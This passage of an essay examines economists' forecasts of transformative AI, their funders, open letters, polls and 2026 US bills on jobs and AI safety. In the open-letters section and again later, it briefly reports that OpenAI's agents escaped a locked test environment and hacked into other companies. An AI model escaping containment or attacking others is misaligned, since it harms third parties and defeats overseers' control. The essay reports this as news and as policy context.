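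The survey offers a rough test of whether economists' training is to blame. If it were, people who had never studied economics should expect far more dramatic effects from the same AI. In the rapid scenario, the median member of the public expected growth of 4.5% in 2050, one percentage point more than economists, but a smaller fall in labour force participation than economists expected. Neither group expected anything like Byrnes's feedback loop. The test is far from conclusive, because everyone saw the same graphs of past growth and the scenario did not describe machines that start companies. But it suggests that many people well outside economics also expect the future to resemble the past.

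### What economists say technologists miss

Many economists have the opposite complaint, that technologists describe what a machine can do and ignore customers, prices and organisations. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab at Yale, makes this complaint in Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article by Ben Casselman. Organisations can be slow to adopt available technology. Many hospitals kept paper records for decades after they could have digitised them, and companies had video calls for years but did not embrace them until the pandemic.

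Prices matter because a machine that becomes very good at a task also makes that task cheap. Falling prices are why computer manufacturing shrank as a share of the American economy even as its productivity rose rapidly. A technologist who multiplied the industry's original share by its productivity gain would have predicted a boom many times larger than the one that occurred.

Demand also came up in the comments on Byrnes's post. A reader asked how AIs could be final consumers, who buy things for their own sake rather than to make money later. Byrnes replied that AIs could want to complete ambitious projects, as some people do, and gave the example of Jeff Bezos, who spends about $2 billion a year on rockets. The reader answered that an AI's spending would be its owners' spending unless the AI had preferences of its own.

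If AIs earned and spent money for themselves, Byrnes's loop could run without human customers. If AIs work for people, the pace depends on how much their owners choose to reinvest, as in Korinek and Suh's model.

The economists' reply is most convincing about the next ten years. Hospitals change slowly and managers are cautious, which are good reasons to expect AI's effects to come late, but they don't show that the effects will stay small.

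### Workshops that assume transformative AI

The NBER tried a different approach at a conference at Stanford in September 2025. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, recount that Brynjolfsson told contributors to "suspend disbelief". They were to assume that AI companies would build what Amodei calls a country of geniuses in a data centre, meaning millions of systems at least as able as the best human minds, each working 10 to 100 times as fast. They were then to work out what would follow in their own fields.

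The sixteen papers treated AI as more than a tool. Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh studied AI agents that take part in markets and might collude or get around rules designed for human psychology. Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig asked whether AI could make central planning more efficient than markets. Diane Coyle and John Poquiz argued, much like Byrnes, that GDP would leave out much of the change.

Other authors accepted the premise and still found limits. Benjamin Jones concluded that physical experiments, regulators and slow adopters would hold back innovation even if intelligence were unlimited. This is some evidence that economists don't predict bottlenecks only because they fail to imagine such powerful AI. The papers don't show how many of their authors expect it to arrive, because they were asked to assume that it would.

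Other organisations have held similar events. *Conference Report* describes Threshold 2030, where 30 economists, AI policy experts and forecasters worked through three scenarios in Boston in October 2024. In December 2025, the IMF's *Scenario Planning Workshop on the Global Economic and Financial Implications* (2025) brought AI experts and economists together for a day and a half. The Windfall Trust, which helps governments prepare for AI's economic effects, has held a workshop in Washington. Nobody seems to have published participants' forecasts from before and after such meetings, so it is hard to know whether the meetings change anyone's mind.

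### Jobs, funders and reputations

Acemoglu suspects that AI executives gain from bold forecasts, and the same suspicion could apply to the growing number of economists who work for them. Korinek runs a group at Anthropic that studies the economics of transformative AI (Buie-Moltz, 2026, *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*). McCrory also works at Anthropic. Aaron Chatterji of Duke University became OpenAI's first chief economist in 2024.

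Korinek held his view before he took the job. He published his AGI scenarios with Suh in 2024, two years before his leave from the University of Virginia began. Companies that expect AGI probably prefer to hire economists who already take it seriously, which would make their staff more bullish than other economists even if no one changed their mind. But McCrory has contradicted his own chief executive about unemployment, and Cowen has forecast only modest growth even though he advises Anthropic.

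An employer can influence what economists publish without changing what they believe. Tom Cunningham, who argued that the dispute is mostly about AI, left OpenAI in 2025 and now works at METR. In December of that year, Wired reported that he had complained in a parting message of a tension between doing rigorous research and advocating for the company. OpenAI defended the team's work as rigorous. If his complaint was fair, the main danger is that unwelcome findings go unpublished, which readers of the published papers could not detect.

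Published company research is easier to check. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes an extreme case in which GDP is 32% higher by 2030. The paper acknowledges that this is far above most outside estimates, and compares it with work on AGI instead.

Funders have interests as well. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of work on AI risk, paid for the survey by Karger and colleagues. Economists in the survey forecast only moderately faster growth even with rapid AI progress, which would probably have disappointed a funder hoping for alarming numbers. Microsoft and the Sloan Foundation support the NBER initiative behind the Stanford conference, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, helped pay for Threshold 2030. Funders like these more plausibly influence researchers' choice of questions than their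 findings.

The economists in the survey had little at stake. They earned $100 an hour for up to ten hours and could win $500 for a well-explained forecast, but nothing for an accurate one. This gave them a reason to write carefully but no financial reason to favour any particular forecast.

Academics who don't work for companies still have reputations to protect. Korinek told the New York Times that many economists shy away from extreme scenarios, a tendency he called "emotionally understandable but practically a really bad idea". A professor who wrongly predicts explosive growth looks more foolish than one who wrongly predicts very little growth, because many colleagues will have made the second mistake too. This could push published forecasts towards the middle, just as the need to attract investors could push executives' forecasts up. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

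### What has changed economists' minds

Paul Krugman based his 2023 view almost entirely on history. In a New York Times column that spring, he wrote that he did not expect language models to have a large effect on the economy before the 2030s. He pointed to the microprocessor, which Intel introduced in 1971 but which did not produce a productivity boom until the mid-1990s.

Acemoglu has changed his forecast little since 2024, although he takes the models seriously. In August 2026 he told Lichtenberg that nobody who uses them could still think of AI as a "stochastic parrot", a program that strings together plausible words without understanding them, and he admired its mathematical proofs. But he said that it still needs "detailed babysitting" and that he saw little evidence of wide adoption outside coding. Customer service employment, for instance, had barely changed. Using the tools can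 persuade him that AI is capable, but he would need data on adoption and jobs to change his forecast much.

Casselman reported in April 2026 that most economists still saw little sign of AI in the job market but had begun to take seriously the possibility that AI would soon disrupt it. Daniel Rock of the University of Pennsylvania thought AI had not yet affected jobs or company productivity much, "but I think it's coming". The employment data had hardly changed, so something else must have changed economists' views.

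Alex Imas was sceptical when ChatGPT appeared. He changed his mind in late 2024 because OpenAI released a model that could work through a problem step by step, and he began to think that AI might matter as much as the Industrial Revolution. In March 2026 he also changed his mind about whether AI was already raising productivity, this time after seeing new data.

Molly Kinder, who studies AI and work at Brookings, shifted her views after trying the new tools in her own work. She found that she no longer needed students or recent graduates for basic research, a job she had once done herself. It is uncertain how far the profession as a whole has shifted, because Casselman interviewed only a handful of people and Karger and colleagues have no earlier round of their survey for comparison.

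The most detailed account comes from Jason Furman of Harvard, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama. In October 2026 he told Axios that, if he had to choose between 20 of the council's staff and current AI, he would regretfully choose the AI. Friends and former colleagues mostly reacted badly. Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, regrets the provocation but estimates that about ten people with AI could do most of what his staff of 35 did. He also thinks AI could do 95% of his own first job at the council, under President Clinton.

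Furman bases his view on using the tools. He built a system called Paperwright that spends two to ten hours turning a short prompt into an economics paper, and he acknowledges that his essay contains almost no data. Colleagues pressed him to take the opposite view, but he did not change his mind. Earlier in 2026 he had described AI's aggregate effect as "small to zero", according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*. That is compatible with his essay, because a council of 35 people could lose most of its staff without affecting national employment.

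Junior staff at the National Economic Council, another White House office, have similar backgrounds, but he thinks their jobs are safer because they spend much of their time running meetings and building coalitions. Economists who judge AI by their own work are testing it on analysis and writing, which it does unusually well. That experience can correct a forecast based on old data, but it could also lead them to expect too much of AI in hospitals and on building sites.

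## Effects on public attention and policy

In July 2026 some of the economists who took rapid AI progress seriously tried to persuade governments to do the same. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised a statement called "We Must Act Now", which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab released on 13 July. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, had signed it by then. Later that week Axios put the number of signatories at nearly 2,000.

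### What the economists signed

The statement runs to four sentences and 88 words, and makes three claims:

1. AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years.
2. This could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. The risks include large-scale job displacement, and the benefits include much higher living standards.
3. Economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand the economics of such AI, and to steer it so that it complements people and benefits society.

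Economists with different forecasts can easily agree with much of this statement because it describes what "may" or "could" happen. An economist who gave rapid progress by 2030 a 14% chance, the average in Karger and colleagues' survey, could sign it honestly. So could Paul Krugman, who in 2023 expected no large effect before the 2030s, because the statement covers the ten years to 2036. Acemoglu signed it, and The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see where AI is taking* reports that he still doubts AI will move as fast as its boosters claim.

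A month earlier the Wall Street Journal had asked 16 leading economists about AI's net effect on jobs. Half expected no change, five expected losses and three expected gains, according to the technology newsletter Platformer. The signatures are good evidence that many economists want to prepare for a transformation, but not that they expect mass job losses. The argument from "could" to "must act now" also assumes that the downsides of acting early are small compared with those of acting late, an assumption Cochrane rejects.

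The statement mentions job displacement but not extinction, so Yann LeCun, who puts the chance of extinction below 0.01%, could sign alongside Yoshua Bengio, another AI pioneer, who has written about managing extreme risks. Even Bengio's comment on signing, reported in KSAT's *Hundreds of economists say 'we must act now' on AI’s economic impact*, was about market forces that might leave most citizens behind. The wording doesn't exclude worse dangers, though, because it gives job displacement only as an example of the risks, and "guardrails" could mean safety tests as easily as labour laws.

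The statement proposes no specific measure, and Axios attributes its broad support to its "tight and vague" wording. Acemoglu wants to redirect the technology, whereas Korinek thinks workers may eventually need an income that doesn't come from work. A legislator could agree with the whole statement and still not know whether to pay for retraining, change the tax code or give people shares in data centres.

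### Three other open letters

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and heads of AI companies signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. The statement included no dates or policy proposals and did not mention jobs.

Employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier" two weeks after the economists' statement. Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counts 1,224 signatures. The staff warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, after which AI could advance faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the American government to support international work on tools for controlling that pace, but did not yet ask for a slowdown. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked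 into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

More than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, signed another letter in September 2025 calling on governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reports that they cited both engineered pandemics and mass unemployment.

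| Letter | Danger mentioned | When | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Human extinction | No date | Treat the risk as a global priority |
| Red lines, September 2025 | Engineered pandemics, mass unemployment, loss of human control | The coming years | International limits by the end of 2026 |
| We Must Act Now, July 2026 | Large-scale job displacement | The next ten years | Study AI's economics and steer AI to complement people |
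| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | AI that people can't understand or control | Possibly soon | Tools to control the pace of automated AI research |

The AI staff described the danger more vaguely than the economists did, but they were more specific about the remedy. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, complained about the phrase "emerging risks", which could mean agents that break out of a test or machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers were right to be ambiguous, because it let people sign without agreeing on how bad things might get. A government could still act on the request, for instance by funding research into how countries could check each other's AI development.

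The signatories work for companies that profit from fast progress, so their worry deserves some weight. But only about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's, and 2% of Google's (including DeepMind's) had signed by the day of publication, according to one count that used staff numbers from LinkedIn. Anthropic's staff supplied nearly half of all the signatures.

### Whether one worry drives out another

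Acemoglu's complaint about the safety debate relies partly on the assumption that people can worry about only one danger at a time, in which case a letter about extinction would draw attention away from workers. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, relied partly on the same assumption. It told readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI poses risks today.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, used three online experiments with 10,800 people to test the claim that such narratives distract from immediate harms. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short opening texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none.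 They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter. The immediate harms included bias, misinformation and job losses.

Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not lower ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harm, which rose by 0.18 points in February and by a statistically insignificant 0.12 points in June.

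The experiments are fairly good evidence that a handful of alarming headlines won't make people care less about job losses. One result does suggest that they distract people. In May, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after adjustment for the number of hypotheses tested. In June, when more people took part and each rated every type of outcome instead of just one, the effect was close to zero and slightly positive.

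The results are weaker evidence about the effect of months of news coverage. Participants could also rate every risk as serious, because these questions did not make them choose between risks. They scored the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate harms, which is odd if they were thinking about human extinction. The ratings may reflect general unease about AI more than a careful comparison of outcomes.

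Later work suggests a different problem, that talk of extinction may not lead people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such messages have failed to produce lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and see no connection with their own lives. They find that warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern. Some of them work for organisations that try to influence opinion or policy on AI, so they may have a stake in the answer. Their finding is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's, since a message can increase worry without getting anyone to write to a legislator.

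Polls also suggest that the two worries go together, as the essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues. In a September 2026 survey, Americans who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). That doesn't prove that one worry causes the other, because people who distrust AI companies may give pessimistic answers to every question.

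### What people fear most

Large majorities of Americans worry about both job losses from AI and its threat to human survival. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026) reports a Pew survey in which 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll from the end of September, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

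These percentages don't show which danger people would put first, because Pew asked what people expected and Quinnipiac asked what concerned them. Someone can be somewhat concerned about an outcome they consider very unlikely. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments come closer to a ranking. Even after reading about existential harms, their participants thought immediate harms were considerably more likely.

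When Quinnipiac asked people to choose between two kinds of serious harm, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. The public therefore seems closer to Acemoglu, who worries most about who controls AI, than to researchers who fear that nobody will be able to control it.

People worry less about their own jobs than about jobs in general. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers fear technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year but far below Pew's 71%. Voters may want help for displaced workers without expecting to need it themselves.

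In a Chapman University survey, Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change or running short of money, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026).

In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of respondents wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Asked about the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

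Democrats and Republicans differ more in how much they worry about AI than in whether they want it regulated. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. But majorities of both parties thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to a survey cited in Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Two-thirds of Americans also told CBS News (2026) in May that government policy would probably or certainly fail to ensure that AI is used appropriately.

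### Warnings with earlier dates

Korinek argues for urgency because AI may leave only a few years to adapt. If such forecasts changed public opinion, economists could win support for a policy by publishing shorter timelines. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether timelines affect opinion in an experiment with 2,440 Americans, summarised in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). They told some participants that transformative AI would cause job losses by 2026, others by 2030 and others by 2060, and gave a control group no forecast.

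Forecasts with earlier dates generally did not make people more worried about losing jobs to AI, or more supportive of a basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. People who read any of the three forecasts were more concerned about unemployment than the control group, but the effect seems small, and their views on policy did not change.

According to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*, the experiment took place in March 2024, when far fewer people had seen an AI agent do a day's work. Participants may also have disbelieved the forecast of 2026, which was then less than two years away. Retraining is so popular in other surveys that a warning could not have raised support for it much, but that can't explain the result for a basic income, which divides people more. Menon and Zhang did not ask about safety rules, so an early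 date might still affect support for those.

Real events don't always change public opinion. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, even though OpenAI's agents had attacked other companies between the two polls.

### Bills about jobs

Members of Congress have proposed many ways to help workers. Those in the table were all still proposals in October 2026, when CBS News described them in *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*.

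| Bill | Introduced | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | 2025 | Large companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs, and the Department of Labor publishes the data |
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | August 2026 | A tax on AI companies that rises with unemployment pays for new jobs |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act | September 2026 | Taxes on digital advertising, AI use and excess profits pay for retraining and other help |
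| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | October 2026 | Unemployment benefits last longer when unemployment is high, and displaced workers get retraining |

Compulsory layoff reports would improve on the voluntary announcements that researchers now count. But employers would still decide whether to blame AI, and a firm that expected higher taxes or bad publicity might give another reason. Surveys of hiring in each occupation would detect more of the damage because they would also cover jobs that firms never filled.

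The Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act would pay benefits for 52 weeks, up from a maximum of 26, if unemployment reached 8.5%. That threshold may be too high for the kind of damage economists expect. Even in the harshest scenario set out by Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, unemployment would rise to only a little over 6%. The bill would work better as insurance against a sudden shock or an ordinary recession.

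Congress has already extended Pell Grants, the main federal grants for students from poorer families, to more short courses. Senator Dave McCormick called this a strong start in a speech that City Journal published as *America and the AI Revolution*, though he thought Congress had to do more.

### Rules for advanced models

American states have gone further on safety. California and New York passed laws on advanced AI in 2025, and Illinois followed in early 2026. Amodei, whose company supported all three, describes them as transparency laws. Such laws aim to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents.

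The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would go beyond disclosure by requiring audits of AI developers and letting the commerce secretary restrict a company's work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Another bill would require companies to maintain a way to shut down their systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently.

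Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal AI legislation has largely stalled. President Trump has called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", but his administration has agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and their leaders want an AI bill, but Trump could veto what they pass.

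A disclosure rule affects a few rich companies and costs the state very little. Retraining or longer unemployment benefits need large sums every year, so legislators also have to agree on a tax. Because of this difference, the state laws don't show that legislators care more about catastrophe than about jobs.

### Competition in Congress

Legislatures have limited time, even if people can worry about two dangers at once. When the debate about slowing AI peaked in mid-September, the House had one week left before a break that lasted until after the midterm elections. That was too little time to deal properly with both safety and jobs, and the House dealt with neither.

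A single bill can also address both AI safety and the workforce. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, with one part on advanced models and another on the workforce. Hendrix reports that it drew immediate criticism because it would override some state AI laws for three years. The critics included consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of trade unions. In this case, the main obstacle was a dispute over state powers rather than competition between labour and safety concerns.

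In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the Frontier Act, and the provisions WLRN describes all concern safety. The sponsors may have set the workforce measures aside to give the safety rules a better chance, in which case the two issues would be competing in a way no survey experiment could detect. Or they may have divided a very long draft into manageable pieces.

Other evidence suggests that concern about safety has drawn little attention away from jobs. New bills about jobs appeared in August, September and October, after the attack by OpenAI's agents had turned attention to safety. Casar sponsored the August bill to tax AI companies while planning the ban on superintelligence.

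Money may become a more serious source of conflict. The two tax bills would use revenue from the AI industry to help workers or create jobs, while Jones wants to tax AI chips to fund safety research. Congress could do both, but each tax would leave less profit for the other to tax. Safety research currently costs so little compared with retraining that even a large increase would take only a small share of the revenue.

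### Whether economists influenced the bills

The July 2026 statement can't have inspired the bill on reporting layoffs, which senators introduced in 2025. The statement could have encouraged the later bills, but the timing is weak evidence of that, since a midterm election was approaching and AI executives had been warning about jobs for more than a year. CBS News discusses the bills in the context of warnings from the heads of AI companies, especially Amodei's forecast of 10–20% unemployment. By contrast, it cites economists mainly as saying that AI has not yet displaced workers on a large scale.

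Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) lists among its supporters Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary who signed the July statement, and Erika McEntarfer, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. McEntarfer said it was good to see a set of policies at a time when many people were urging policymakers to take the disruption seriously. Their endorsements don't show that they helped shape the bill, and neither claimed to have done so.

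Research has had a more visible influence on how politicians argue. Without naming a study, McCormick challenged predictions of mass unemployment by telling his audience that early evidence suggested the companies investing most in AI were hiring. He still called for help for workers.

### Amodei's two sets of proposals

In a June 2026 essay, Amodei called for independent tests of the most advanced models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government would be able to block a model that failed. He also proposed better data on job displacement, wage insurance, tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs and, if the demand for labour fell permanently, long-term income support funded by taxes on companies or capital gains.

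In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. None is a labour-market measure. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Casar replied that only a ban would be enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's safety standards far too low to justify its part in the race.

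A speed limit might still help workers by giving them more time to adjust. Amodei wrote in June that policy is most useful for gaining time. Suppose a company develops a much stronger model every six months, and the wait lengthens each cycle to eight or nine months. Over four years it would produce five or six new models instead of eight. If better models cause the displacement, workers would have longer to retrain and firms longer to create other work. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages collapse only when automation outpaces investment, so a slower pace could even prevent the collapse.

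But if slow adoption limits AI's impact, as many economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expect, a delay of two or three months at Anthropic would make little difference to jobs. In that case, safety alone would have to justify the November proposals, and workers would depend on the wage insurance and income support that Amodei proposed in June.
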